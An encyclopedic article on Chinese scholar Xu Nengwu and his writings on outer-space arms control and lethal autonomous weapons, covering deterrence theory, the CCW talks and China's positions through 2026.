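# Xu Nengwu: career and writings on space security and military AI

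## Career at the National University of Defense Technology and work on outer space security

Xu Nengwu (徐能武) is a Chinese scholar of international security and arms control. He is a professor at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university in Changsha, Hunan province. He writes mostly about outer space security and the military use of artificial intelligence, a subject he took up in 2018 with work on autonomous weapons.

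The records of two of Xu's articles, from 2019 and 2020, list him in the College of Arts and Sciences at NUDT, a university known abroad mainly for engineering, especially its Tianhe supercomputers. The 2020 record gives his title as professor. He was publishing on space by 2014, when he and Huang Changyun wrote a 23-page article, *Space Deterrence: Changes in the U.S. Strategic Deterrence System and Global Strategic Stability*, for the Chinese journal *Foreign Affairs Review*.

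Most other details of his career are not in the public record, including his date of birth, his education, when he joined NUDT, his earlier posts, any research centres he has belonged to, what he teaches, and whether he holds a military rank. Knowing his rank would help somewhat in judging how official his views are, since Chinese military universities employ both serving officers and civilians.

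### Arms control and weapons in orbit

Arms control means agreed limits on developing, producing, deploying or using weapons, or on the facilities, activities and people connected with them. It does not have to involve disarmament. Two rivals who expect to stay rivals can both gain from a limit on missiles or a ban on some kind of test, provided each can check that the other complies. This checking is called verification, and many proposals fail over it.

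The first difficulty in space arms control is deciding what to limit. Armed forces have used satellites since the early Cold War to take photographs, relay messages, fix positions and warn of missile launches, and hardly anyone expects them to stop. Weaponisation is narrower than military use and means placing weapons in orbit or building weapons to attack objects there. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, but it does not forbid conventional weapons in orbit or missiles fired from the ground at satellites.

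China and Russia have proposed a further treaty, usually called the PPWT, which would ban placing any weapon in space and threatening or using force against space objects. The United States opposes it, objecting among other things that the draft has no system of verification and would let states go on building and testing ground-based anti-satellite missiles.

China has anti-satellite missiles and tested one in 2007, and the United States alleges that it has since widened its range of anti-satellite methods. China also has a great deal to lose, because only the United States has more satellites in orbit or relies on them more heavily, according to *寻求太空战略稳定* (2026), a paper by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) on British and Chinese views of space. The paper also explains why people who study nuclear war are interested in satellites. Armed forces on land, at sea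 and in the air depend on them, so a real or apparent threat to a satellite could cause escalation elsewhere, up to the nuclear level.

### Space deterrence and strategic stability

Xu and Huang's title puts their question in terms of deterrence theory. The United States was adjusting the forces it uses to deter attack, space was part of that adjustment, and Xu and Huang asked how this affected global strategic stability. Strategic stability, a Cold War term, roughly means that no nuclear power has a good reason to strike first or expects to gain much from an arms race.

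A title shows only the question a paper addresses. *Starlink Militarization and Its Impact on Global Strategic Stability*, a 2023 article by NUDT researchers Du Yanyun and Zhang Huang, gives a full answer to a question like Xu's. The article, which the Washington think tank CSIS has translated, is about SpaceX's network of internet satellites. Its conclusions are not evidence of Xu's, but it explains the theory that a question like his draws on unusually carefully.

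Du and Zhang sort earlier research into two models. In the first, which they call enabling, satellites matter because of their effect on nuclear forces. Reconnaissance satellites probably made the Cold War safer because each superpower could count the other's missiles, see preparations for a surprise attack and check that the other was keeping to agreements. But satellites can also guide long-range conventional strikes or feed tracking data to missile defences, which makes a rival worry that its nuclear forces might not survive an attack or get through those defences. In the second model, substitution, space weapons are a deterrent in their own right, alongside nuclear weapons. Du and Zhang describe a new triad of nuclear, space and information technology, the last of which includes AI.

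They then divide strategic stability into first-strike stability, crisis stability and arms race stability. For first-strike stability, they draw on Thomas Schelling, the American economist who described the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". I may not want a war, but if I think you believe I am about to attack, I have a reason to strike first, and so do you. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst of nuclear strategy, quantified this with what he called the critical risk.

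A simplified version goes as follows. A state in a crisis can strike or wait. Let W be the value to it of peace, S the value of striking first, and R the value of taking the first blow and retaliating, with W the best of the three and R the worst. If the state puts the chance of an enemy attack at p, then waiting is worth (1 − p)W + pR on average. Striking becomes the better choice once p rises above

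(W − S) / (W − R).

This ratio is the critical risk. The numerator is what the state loses by striking first instead of having peace, and the denominator is what it loses by being struck first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that peace is worth 0, striking first −40 and being struck first −100. The state should then strike only if it thinks an attack is more than 40% likely. If it acquires satellites that can find most of the enemy's mobile missile launchers, it can destroy more of them in a first strike and will suffer less in return. S then improves from −40 to −10, and the threshold drops to 10%. The enemy can make the same calculation and has more reason to expect an attack, so its own estimate of p rises.

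Under the deterrence approach, the danger is wider than a ban on space weapons would suggest, because satellites that only observe and transmit can make a first strike more tempting even when nobody has put a weapon in orbit.

Du and Zhang make three arguments about Starlink and arms races, which vary in strength. The first concerns the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten others into arming. They say arms control has traditionally worked by limiting offensive weapons, which was feasible because an intercontinental missile is plainly offensive and a missile defence plainly defensive. Starlink could serve both purposes, so a rival has to plan for the worse one. This account oversimplifies the history, because the line between offence and defence was blurred long before Starlink. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited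 missile *defences*, because each feared that a side with a good shield would feel free to attack. Du and Zhang also suggest that the satellites might ram ballistic missiles in flight. This is hard to believe because Starlink's engines are weak and change an orbit slowly, while an intercontinental missile is in flight for about half an hour.

Their second argument is that lower costs have increased the number of parties to bring into any agreement, many of them companies. High costs used to limit military space technology to a few parties. Building and launching WorldView-4, a 2,500-kilogram imaging satellite, cost $850 million; they put the cost of a Starlink satellite at about $1 million. Airbus in Europe, Telesat in Canada and OneWeb are also in the satellite constellation business.

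The third argument, about verification, is much the best. An inspector can look for a nuclear weapons programme because it needs things that are hard to hide, such as centrifuges, reactors, enriched uranium and test explosions. But an inspector cannot tell from a satellite's hardware whether its camera or radio link will serve a farmer or an artillery battery. Starlink satellites already steer themselves away from debris and other spacecraft. Du and Zhang argue that an operator could in principle rewrite the software to steer them towards a target instead. Even if the satellites might not make good weapons, an inspection before launch would not reveal code that the operator uploads a year later.

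### Why space rules have stalled

Du and Zhang attribute governments' failure to agree even on the simpler things to the balance of power. They argue that a state with a clear technological lead does not seek arms control. At first it wants to stay supreme. It settles for an advantage when competitors appear, and becomes interested in mutual deterrence and treaties only when the two sides are roughly level. In their view, the United States still dominates space and wants to keep its freedom of action there, so it blocks the Chinese and Russian drafts and offers voluntary norms of "responsible behaviour" instead. They quote the Chinese disarmament ambassador Li Song, who told a UN committee in 2022 that such norms would produce a space order that was "U.S.-led, other countries following the rules".

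The argument that the leading power signs a treaty only when a rival has caught up has some historical support, since the United States and the Soviet Union were near-equals in space when they agreed to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. It fits less well with Du and Zhang's recommendations of continued dialogue under the United Nations that includes companies and researchers, joint handling of space, cyber, AI and nuclear risks, and better forecasting of technological developments. If the argument is right, dialogue will not bring a treaty much closer. The argument also implies that China should catch up, though Du and Zhang do not include this among their recommendations. They write that China has long held to the "non-militarization" of outer space, which is hard to reconcile with its 2007 anti-satellite missile test.

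Chinese legal writers give a different explanation. For example, *外空军控国际规则发展的困境与解决*, an article on the difficulties of developing international rules for space arms control, also begins with American policy, arguing that a new US space defence strategy raises the risk of an arms race. But it locates the obstacle in the rules themselves. Hard law binds the states that accept it, while soft law, such as resolutions and codes of conduct, is not binding. The article identifies three problems: new space rules are increasingly soft law, soft and hard rules compete, and soft rules multiply without order. It proposes making binding law the core and bringing the soft rules into line with it, guided by the UN Charter, the Outer Space Treaty and UN resolutions on space arms control.

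If American dominance faded, the power account implies that a treaty should become achievable, while the legal account implies that states would still face overlapping codes and resolutions that someone would have to sort out. The legal account is probably too critical of soft law, though, since the 1967 treaty grew out of a non-binding declaration of principles that the UN General Assembly had adopted four years earlier.

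The lawyers differ in emphasis. *外空安全面临的新挑战及其国际法律规制* (2020), by the jurist Li Shouping, treats military activity as one of three threats to security in space, along with debris and the new constellations of small satellites in low orbit. Li argues that existing law restrains military uses of space but not enough to prevent an arms race, and that it has no dedicated rules for the constellations. This view leaves room for countries to cooperate before there is a balance of power, since debris from any country endangers every country's satellites.

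*防止外空军备竞赛的规则博弈与未来发展*, on the contest over rules to prevent an arms race in space, is closer to Du and Zhang. It treats the stalemate as entirely political. In its account, the United States has used procedure to hold up talks on a binding text, while China and Russia have tried to get around this by having the General Assembly set up a group of government experts. The article suggests that norms of responsible behaviour would introduce standards that conflict with existing international law, and it argues that some of what Western governments call "space threats" is lawful. It predicts that the two camps will keep fighting over procedure and substance for the foreseeable future.

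That dispute is partly about vocabulary. SIPRI also finds that China and Britain use different concepts and terms even where their worries about space overlap. In *Reshaping a Balanced Context of Space Arms Control*, Wang, Zhang and Hu (2026) argue for shifting the discussion towards "stability" and "deterrence", the terms Xu and Huang had put in their title twelve years earlier. They say that negotiators seldom talk about these in space, whether by design or by oversight, but constantly talk about "sustainability" and "threat".

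## Articles on autonomous weapons, 2018 to 2020

In 2018 Xu began writing about autonomous weapons, another subject on which disputes over terms have slowed talks. Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are, roughly, weapons that can select targets and attack them with lethal force without human intervention. States have argued about the definition for more than a decade because it determines which of their own weapons a treaty would cover.

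States have mostly debated lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 UN treaty is meant to ban or restrict weapons that cause needless suffering to soldiers or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its restrictions are in separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary bombs, and a state can join the treaty without accepting every protocol. In 1995 the members added a protocol against lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely, and supporters of a ban on LAWS often cite this as a precedent. The members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

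The CCW talks on LAWS began with informal meetings from 2014 to 2016. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), made up of state representatives, has continued them since 2017. According to Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink*, the member states first told the group to produce a specific outcome in November 2019. Xu's first two articles on the subject therefore date from before this instruction, when the GGE only had to discuss the problem.

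### The 2018 and 2019 articles

Xu wrote the first article with Ge Hongchang for *Contemporary International Relations*, a journal of a Beijing think tank. It came out in the year China told the GGE that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Zhu Qichao and Long Kun (2019) listed the article among representative work on AI and military change in *自主武器如何变革未来战争*, their review of a book on autonomous weapons by the American analyst Paul Scharre. This is weak evidence of wider influence, since both reviewers were at Xu's university and Long, then a master's student in Xu's college, was already writing with him.

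Xu and Long's 2019 article in the *Journal of International Security Studies* describes where states in the CCW talks agreed and disagreed on the technical, ethical, legal and military levels. The division is useful because a government can be willing to compromise on one level but not on another.

The main technical dispute was over what the talks were about. Hardly any government wanted them to cover ordinary remotely piloted drones, and governments agreed that any rules should leave civilian AI research alone, but they could not agree where automation ends and autonomy begins. Zhu Rongsheng, Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Su Shi write in a report for Tsinghua University that the GGE was stuck for a time in a circular debate about such basic terms. The idea of "human control" then gave the talks a new focus. The three writers think its vagueness helped somewhat, since it gave each side room to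 explain its position.

Governments disagreed over whether it is ethically wrong for a machine to kill a person, even in a lawful attack. Some thought it was, because they believed someone should weigh a human life before ending it. The United States replied that more precise weapons could spare civilians, which would be an ethical argument for autonomy. Both sides accepted that people remain responsible for what their weapons do.

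The CCW's members also accepted that international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others, and included this in the eleven guiding principles they affirmed in 2019. They disagreed over whether existing law is enough. Austria, Brazil and Chile wanted to negotiate a binding instrument, while the United States and Russia saw no need for one.

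On the military level, governments shared a fear that terrorists might acquire the weapons, but they disagreed about the effect of states having them. A general staff sees faster reactions and fewer soldiers at risk as advantages, while a weaker neighbour expects them to lead to more wars.

Xu and Long also considered what the talks might produce. In 2018 the GGE had discussed four options: a binding instrument, a political declaration, further work on human control and existing law, and no new legal measures. The consensus rule favoured the weaker options, because any state could block a treaty by withholding its agreement. The guiding principles were what this procedure could produce quickly. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that, as late as November 2026, Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate" in a CCW conference's final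 report.

### Obstacles to a treaty

In a 2020 article in *Global Review*, a Shanghai journal, Long and Xu moved from describing the talks to proposing controls on autonomous weapons. Long is the first author of the article, which presents their joint views and includes recommendations to China. Before proposing any controls, they identify five obstacles that have made control so difficult.

They first discuss the disputed definition of autonomous weapons, and recommend one close to that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (2016), which counts as autonomous any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. "Select" covers searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. "Attack" covers using force against it or destroying it. The Red Cross definition includes some weapons that armies already own, which the Red Cross regards as a strength because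 lawyers can then study existing weapons instead of imagined ones. Governments that own such weapons have a reason to prefer a narrower definition. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, reports that states remain divided over whether lethality belongs in the definition. Some of the states that want it included also want the term to cover only effects on people, which would leave out attacks on objects.

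States also differ in political will. Long and Xu counted 29 states in favour of a ban, when the CCW had about 125 members, and most of the leading military powers were not among the 29. Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues later studied the split between a group of developed states led by the United States and a coalition of thirteen developing states. They held 21 interviews with members of national delegations and observed six GGE meetings. They found that a state's idea of human control depends heavily on its capacity for weapons research, its resources for negotiating and its historical experience of the use of force. If they are right, better drafting will not resolve the disagreement, because the delegations use the same words to pursue different aims.

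The third obstacle is the military temptation to build autonomous weapons. A drone that needs a pilot's approval is useless once an enemy jams its radio link, and a person is too slow to approve each shot against a large volley of missiles. A government might prefer a world without these weapons and still build them in case its rival does.

Accountability, the fourth, is unclear because many people contribute to an autonomous attack. Suppose a drone kills a family in a car that its software has classified as a military vehicle. The commander relied on a test report, the programmer never saw the battlefield, and the manufacturer met the contract. A war crimes conviction generally requires that someone meant to do wrong or knowingly accepted it. Here perhaps nobody did, and punishing the drone would serve no purpose.

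The last obstacle is verification, which other arms control treaties do the least to solve. The software that makes a weapon autonomous is easy to copy and to hide in civilian products. A program that recognises vehicles for a traffic camera can do much of the same task for a missile. Inspectors can count missile silos, which take months to dig, but an engineer can copy a targeting program to a thousand drones in an afternoon and delete it before an inspection. Du and Zhang found the same difficulty with Starlink satellites, though it is less severe there because the satellites are few enough to list.

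Inspecting hardware instead might help if autonomous weapons depended on some part that few factories can make. The report *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) mentions such a manufacturing bottleneck as a possibility, but says it is unclear what hardware-based verification would look like or how feasible it would be. The approach is unpromising for small drones, because their motors, cameras and chips are on general sale.

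### The proposed controls

Long and Xu begin their remedies with the definition of autonomy. They borrow from Scharre the idea that autonomy has three dimensions: the task the machine performs, its relationship to the human operator while performing it, and the sophistication of its decision-making. People often fail to distinguish these, which caused much of the confusion in Geneva. A drone that lands itself is highly autonomous in that task, but this does not call for a treaty. A naval mine is very simple, yet it explodes without human approval. Sophistication is therefore different from independence, and the law has most reason to be concerned with independence in the task of killing.

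An operator can have one of three standard relationships to the machine. With a human *in* the loop, a person must authorise each attack. With a human *on* the loop, the machine can attack by itself, but a person supervises and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody takes part in the attack once the machine is running.

The next principle is that every weapon should leave humans a minimum of judgement over life and death. A person who presses a button every time a light comes on is in the loop but exercises no judgement. To judge, the operator needs to know what the target is and who is near it, and needs enough time to refuse. Nobody has agreed on how much information or time is enough, so somebody still has to turn the principle into a rule.

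Long and Xu then apply four standards from humanitarian law. Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires feasible steps to spare civilians, including calling off an attack if the target proves to be wrong. Public conscience comes from an 1899 clause under which principles of humanity and conscience give people in war some protection even where no specific rule exists.

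Some of these standards are harder for a machine to meet than others. Distinction depends partly on recognition, which has improved enormously since 2020, but a soldier who is surrendering may look very like one who is not. Proportionality is harder, because there is no common unit for comparing a bridge with the people living beside it, and the bridge's value depends on a battle plan that may have changed since the drone took off. Public conscience gives a government the least guidance, though opponents of autonomous weapons can use it as a legal argument in cases the other standards don't cover.

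Under national legal review, a government would apply the standards before a weapon reaches its army. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already obliges its parties to check whether a new weapon would break international law. The procedure is cheap and familiar, and it lets a government's own engineers and lawyers examine secret equipment, but it also means that the government examines itself. Gerald Mako (2026), in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, points out that China gives outsiders very little information about its reviews, that other major powers also share little about their autonomous weapons, and that compliance is almost impossible to verify as a result. A review also covers only the version of the software that the lawyers saw, and retraining can change how a weapon identifies targets without any change to its hardware.

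Long and Xu would put the main international rules in a new CCW protocol, as states did for blinding lasers in 1995. The CCW includes the major military powers, but it works by consensus, so the states with the most to give up would have to agree to the text. The laser protocol is a mixed precedent because armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers and kept lasers for finding ranges and guiding bombs, whereas autonomy may be useful in nearly every kind of weapon.

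The ban would cover only fully autonomous lethal weapons. There is a good case for this limit. A ban on everything in the broad definition would include defensive guns that shoot down missiles, which no navy will give up, and a treaty does not restrain the main producers if they refuse to join it. But most of the weapons likely to appear soon would remain legal under the narrower ban.

The scope of the ban also depends on what "fully" means, and China's official definition is very narrow. As Mako describes it, a weapon belongs in the prohibited class only if it has all five of these traits: it is lethal, allows no human intervention, cannot be stopped, has indiscriminate effects and evolves beyond control. China had listed the same five in a paper of April 2018, two years before Long and Xu's article. Hardly any general would want such a weapon, so a state would lose almost nothing by giving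 it up. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, likewise observe that China has repeatedly supported a legal ban while promoting a narrow understanding of the weapons concerned. Long and Xu prefer a much broader definition than the official one, but their ban is still narrow, and a negotiator could narrow it further by interpreting it to require all five traits.

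### The same drone in three positions

As an invented example of how the proposal would work, suppose an army sends a drone to search ten square kilometres of farmland. The drone has a camera, a small missile and software that recognises artillery.

In the first setting, a human is in the loop. The drone finds a gun and sends back a picture, and an operator looks at it and authorises the missile. Long and Xu's ban does not cover this weapon, but the army must still put it through legal review, and the operator must refuse to authorise the missile if there is a farmhouse next to the gun and the likely deaths would be excessive.

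The second setting puts the operator on the loop. The drone announces its target and fires after twenty seconds unless the operator stops it. This is also outside the ban, because a person can intervene, but it may not meet the minimum of human judgement. Twenty seconds may be enough to judge one target in open country. If the same operator is supervising twelve drones and they all find targets at once, there are fewer than two seconds for each. A reviewer who tested a single drone would have missed this problem, because the weapon itself is unchanged.

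In the third setting, the human is out of the loop, and the drone searches, chooses and fires with nobody watching. Long and Xu would ban it if its targets include people, even if it makes fewer mistakes than the operator did. If it attacks only unmanned radars, its status depends on the dispute over lethality. Judged by the Chinese government's five traits, it would probably be legal even against soldiers, because it can tell a gun from a tractor and does not rewrite its own software.

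All three settings use the same aircraft, and the difference between the second and the third may be one line of code that determines what happens when the radio link fails. A drone that holds its fire when it loses contact stays within the rules, but one that carries on alone becomes a banned weapon as soon as the enemy jams the link, which is when its owner will most want it to carry on. The proposal would have to regulate what the drone does without a signal, which an inspector cannot see by looking at the drone.

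### Tracing killings after the fact

Long and Xu want binding verification that would trace unlawful killings back to those responsible. This avoids the hopeless task of searching every computer in a country for forbidden code. Investigators would start from a death, which is hard to hide, and work backwards through wreckage, witnesses, radio intercepts and the weapon's own records.

Requiring a state to keep records of every attack, and to hand them over after a suspicious one, is a sensible answer to the problem of accountability. A commander could no longer end the matter by blaming the machine. Engineers can also make the records difficult to falsify. For example, the army could compute a short digital fingerprint of each record on the day of the attack and deposit the fingerprint with an international body. Any later change to the record would produce a different fingerprint. The army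 would keep the records themselves secret unless an inquiry began.

Tracing unlawful killings is a much weaker answer to hidden software, because the ban is on attacking without human control, and such an attack can otherwise be lawful. If the drone in the third setting destroys an enemy gun and kills its crew, the army has broken the ban, but there is no unlawful killing to investigate. Tracing would identify an operator who deliberately approves a strike on a school, but that crime does not break the ban.

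Even if an investigation begins, the physical evidence may not show whether a person approved the launch. Chemical weapons leave residues that a laboratory can identify, but a missile makes the same crater either way, and the best proof of approval is in the files of the state under suspicion. A digital fingerprint shows that nobody altered a record afterwards, but not that the record was true when it was made, since a dishonest army could program the drone to write "operator approved" every time.

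Tracing killings is also badly timed, as some made-up figures show. If a state gains 10 from cheating in secret and loses 40 when exposed, cheating is worthwhile whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. In peacetime, the software sits unused on a server and tracing killings has no chance of exposing it, so a state can prepare to break the ban without risk. In a war, the chance of exposure rises, but so does the gain from cheating. If the autonomous mode might save the state from defeat and is worth 160, the chance of exposure would have to reach 80% to deter it, and investigators may not reach the battlefield until the war is over.

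Inspectors could partly fix this by investigating suspected autonomous attacks whether or not the deaths were unlawful, and by testing a sample of drones in advance, jamming the link to see what the drones do. These tests would catch a careless state but do little against one that loads different software after the inspectors leave, which was Long and Xu's original worry.

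## Advice to China, public roles and later events

In the same 2020 article, Long and Xu advise China to negotiate through the United Nations, propose an international AI centre and address autonomous nuclear weapons first. They say China should define LAWS as fully autonomous weapons, refuse to let machines make life-and-death decisions and keep any treaty from restricting civilian AI. They also advise China to keep developing military AI in case the talks fail.

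Some of this advice was safe. China already favoured the UN, and the CCW's consensus rule lets it block any text it dislikes. Governments in the GGE had also agreed not to restrict civilian AI.

The proposal to begin with nuclear weapons is more interesting, because only nine states have them, so an agreement would need few signatures, and a mistake by an autonomous nuclear weapon would be far worse than one by a small drone. But the CCW covers only conventional weapons, so China would have to raise the subject somewhere else. Russia would be an awkward partner, because it has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could cross an ocean.

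In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no way to verify compliance, and it was narrower than a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons because it would still have let a president order a launch and leave the rest to a machine. The agreement is weak evidence that anyone had listened to Long and Xu, because the United States, Britain and France had published a similar commitment in 2022.

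The AI centre also has a possible successor in the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 and China hoped to host in Shanghai. The resemblance is loose, as Li was mostly talking about civilian AI, and governments and academics had already suggested many kinds of international AI bodies.

### The military project behind the article

The article came from a 2018 project of the Office for International Military Cooperation. The office handles the foreign relations of the Chinese armed forces under the Central Military Commission, which commands them. Its officials could use research on LAWS in meetings with foreign officers and diplomats, and somebody there probably read a version of the findings. The project links the article to policy more closely than the authors' university posts do.

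The project doesn't show that the office took the advice. Officials sometimes pay for research to get new ideas, and sometimes to get arguments for a position they already hold. On at least one point, the government influenced the scholars. China gave the CCW its paper on LAWS in April 2018, and two years later Long and Xu took from it the criterion that an attack cannot be stopped once it has begun.

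In 2018 China wanted to ban only the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but Long and Xu would also ban their development. Even if China later adopted this wider ban, it would be hard to attribute the change to their article, because many other governments had already asked for one.

### A weapon that nobody can stop

The obvious objection to the stopping criterion is that it exempts almost any real weapon. Commanders want the option to call off an attack because the target may move, their own troops may arrive or a ceasefire may begin. An engineer can usually add an abort command to a drone with a radio. The drone then falls outside the definition, even if its operator never uses the command and would not know when to use it.

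The Harpy, an Israeli drone that China bought in the 1990s, circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives on the source without human approval. Its maker later produced a related drone, the Harop, whose operator can break off an attack. If the law bans only weapons that people cannot stop, a similar change could make a banned weapon legal even though it still selects every target itself.

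The criterion also describes a property that has little to do with autonomy. A gunner cannot recall an artillery shell, but nobody calls the shell autonomous, because the gunner chose where to aim it. Most ethical concern about LAWS is over who chooses the target. The ability to stop an attack matters mainly because it gives a person a second chance to make that choice.

China's official definition is narrower still, because a weapon must have all five traits to meet it. According to Mako, a 2022 Chinese working paper would allow every autonomous weapon outside that definition, provided that humans have "appropriate" involvement. Mako reads this as closer to supervision, with a human on the loop, than to human approval of each attack. China could therefore accept a weapon that fails to tell civilians from soldiers in a crowded street.

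Mako adds that responsibility is harder to assign just below the threshold, where a supervisor could have intervened but had little time or information. The commander who released the weapon can then blame the supervisor, who can blame the software. If nobody could have intervened, a court might at least blame the commander.

Fourteen states, among them Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, proposed a different test in 2023. Their protocol would have banned autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and required strict human oversight of the rest. This test is better in principle, because it would ban a drone that its operator can stop but which cannot recognise a civilian. It is harder to apply, since it would rely on each government to review its own weapons. The proposal did not win consensus.

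Long and Xu reply that a narrow ban meets less resistance. This is plausible, and states can tighten a weak treaty later, as the CCW's members did in 1996 when they strengthened its weak 1980 protocol on landmines.

The CCW's first protocol bans weapons that injure people with fragments X-rays cannot detect. States accepted the ban easily, largely because hardly any army used such weapons, and it changed very little on the battlefield. A ban covering only those LAWS that humans cannot stop might also be easy to accept and have little effect. It could even do some harm if governments treated it as approval for everything it left out.

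### Research, development and preparing for failure

Long and Xu want to ban the development of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but they also warn against hasty limits on research. These positions are compatible if research means general work on subjects such as machine vision, and development means building a particular weapon. With autonomous weapons, however, general research becomes weapon development only at a very late stage.

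If an army wants a drone that finds and attacks tanks, its engineers first train software to recognise tanks, then program the drone to search an area, avoid obstacles and steer a missile. The same work is useful for a legal drone that needs an operator's approval before firing. The engineers have developed the banned weapon only when they remove the request for approval and any means of stopping the attack. An army could therefore spend years preparing without breaking the rule, then finish the weapon in a few days.

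The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar difficulty. It bans the development of biological weapons but does not expressly ban research, partly because doctors and armies need to study diseases to protect people from them. The convention has no verification system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. Long and Xu's distinction reasonably describes what governments should do, but it would restrain only those that already meant to comply.

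Their advice to keep developing military AI makes the difficulty worse. Other states would see China building drones and targeting software but could not be sure it would keep a human in control, so they would have more reason to build their own.

A government might still follow the advice, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose China values a treaty at 50 and counts being unprepared when talks fail as a loss of 100. Developing the technology costs 5, but it also alarms other states and cuts the chance of a treaty from 40% to 20%. If China holds back, it can expect 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 100 = −40. If it goes ahead, it will be prepared either way and can expect 0.2 × 50 − 5 = 5. Going ahead is better for China even though it makes a treaty less likely. The United States can make the same calculation about China.

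The result depends mostly on how much a state loses by being unprepared. If that loss were 10 instead of 100, holding back would be worth 14 and would be the better choice. The main questions are therefore how decisive autonomous weapons would be in a war and whether a state that started late could catch up.

Other Chinese scholars give the same double advice. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, a *Global Review* article on American military AI and strategic stability, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) argue that the United States is letting AI spread from conventional into nuclear forces, which they think makes a pre-emptive nuclear strike more likely in a crisis. They also expect an arms race in which the technology is harder to control and each side knows less about the other's weapons. They want China to promote global rules and look for common interests with the United States, while greatly improving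 its own ability to fight with AI. The last recommendation would feed the arms race they describe. Long and Xu's influence is harder to trace because a policy that matches their advice could have come from several other people.

### Later writing and public roles

Xu's work on military AI after 2020 is hard to establish. Long and Xu may also have written *人工智能军事应用的国际安全风险与治理路径*, a 2022 article on the international security risks of military AI and ways of governing them, but their authorship is unconfirmed. If so, they had moved from LAWS to the much wider subject of military AI, which includes software that a ban on LAWS would not cover, such as programs that analyse intelligence or recommend targets to a human officer.

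Chinese diplomats had already widened the subject in this way in 2021, when China gave the CCW a position paper on regulating military AI in general, with proposals on matters from strategic security to how engineers develop and operate the systems. China's submission to the UN on military AI (2025) builds on that paper. In the submission, China calls for humans to control weapon systems and bear final responsibility, for multilateral rules, and for risk reduction that does not hinder innovation or peaceful uses. China accepts that states will develop legitimate defences but asks them, especially the great powers, not to seek absolute military superiority through AI.

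These points are close to several of Long and Xu's recommendations, but they are general enough that most governments could agree to them, so the overlap is weak evidence of where China got them.

No source establishes that Xu has held an advisory post, commented on military AI in the press or had a formal role at a conference. He may still have influence, since a professor at a military university could advise officials without any public record of it.

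His university takes part in China's arms control diplomacy. It hosted the third Yuelu Arms Control Forum on 7 and 8 July 2026. China News Service (2026), in *第三届岳麓军控论坛在国防科技大学举行*, reported that the organisers expected about 140 Chinese and foreign representatives. The programme included a dialogue on strategic stability and scenario discussions. The announcement names no participants, and it is not established whether Xu took part, though he would have been an obvious person to invite.

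### The talks in 2025 and 2026

During 2025 the GGE kept revising a "rolling text", a draft of possible rules, from session to session. In September, 39 states asked for immediate negotiations on a binding instrument based on this draft. On 6 November, 156 states in the General Assembly's committee on disarmament voted for a resolution urging the GGE to complete its work. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained.

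The abstention fits China's stated position, which is to support a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe". Mako explains that this means after states have agreed on definitions and scope. The position is partly reasonable, because a government would like to know what it is negotiating about. But states usually settle definitions by negotiating, and under the consensus rule a single government can block agreement. Long and Xu's advice to define LAWS narrowly might have helped resolve this problem if other states had accepted the definition.

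China published a white paper on arms control later in November 2025, but its position in the talks did not visibly change. Mako found no new working papers and no change in rhetoric in the GGE's consultations as of early 2026. In March, the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin criticised American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. In *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI* (2026), the published version of his remarks, Jiang warned against giving algorithms the power of life and death. Long and Xu had advised China to take the same position. But Jiang was answering a question about the United States and did not need to say how much control a Chinese operator must have.

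The GGE adopted its report in September 2026, after the United States and Russia had weakened the text. The CCW's review conference, a meeting of all its members, opened in Geneva on 16 November. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. The campaign's director said about a dozen countries were opposed, including the United States, Israel and Russia. Halfway through the conference, the group counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Long and Xu had counted 29 states in favour of a ban, but the figures are not quite comparable, because a state can support binding rules without wanting to ban much.

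According to Løvold, delegates gradually weakened the main proposal, which was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, they had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. On Friday somebody suggested a "framework protocol", though few people seemed to know what that was. Treaty supporters then offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. Under the text at about two on Saturday morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and neither was in the text by half past three.

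The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Work on the text will continue until 2028, and the GGE will recommend whether it should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise attributed the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Løvold's account of the last night does not mention China.

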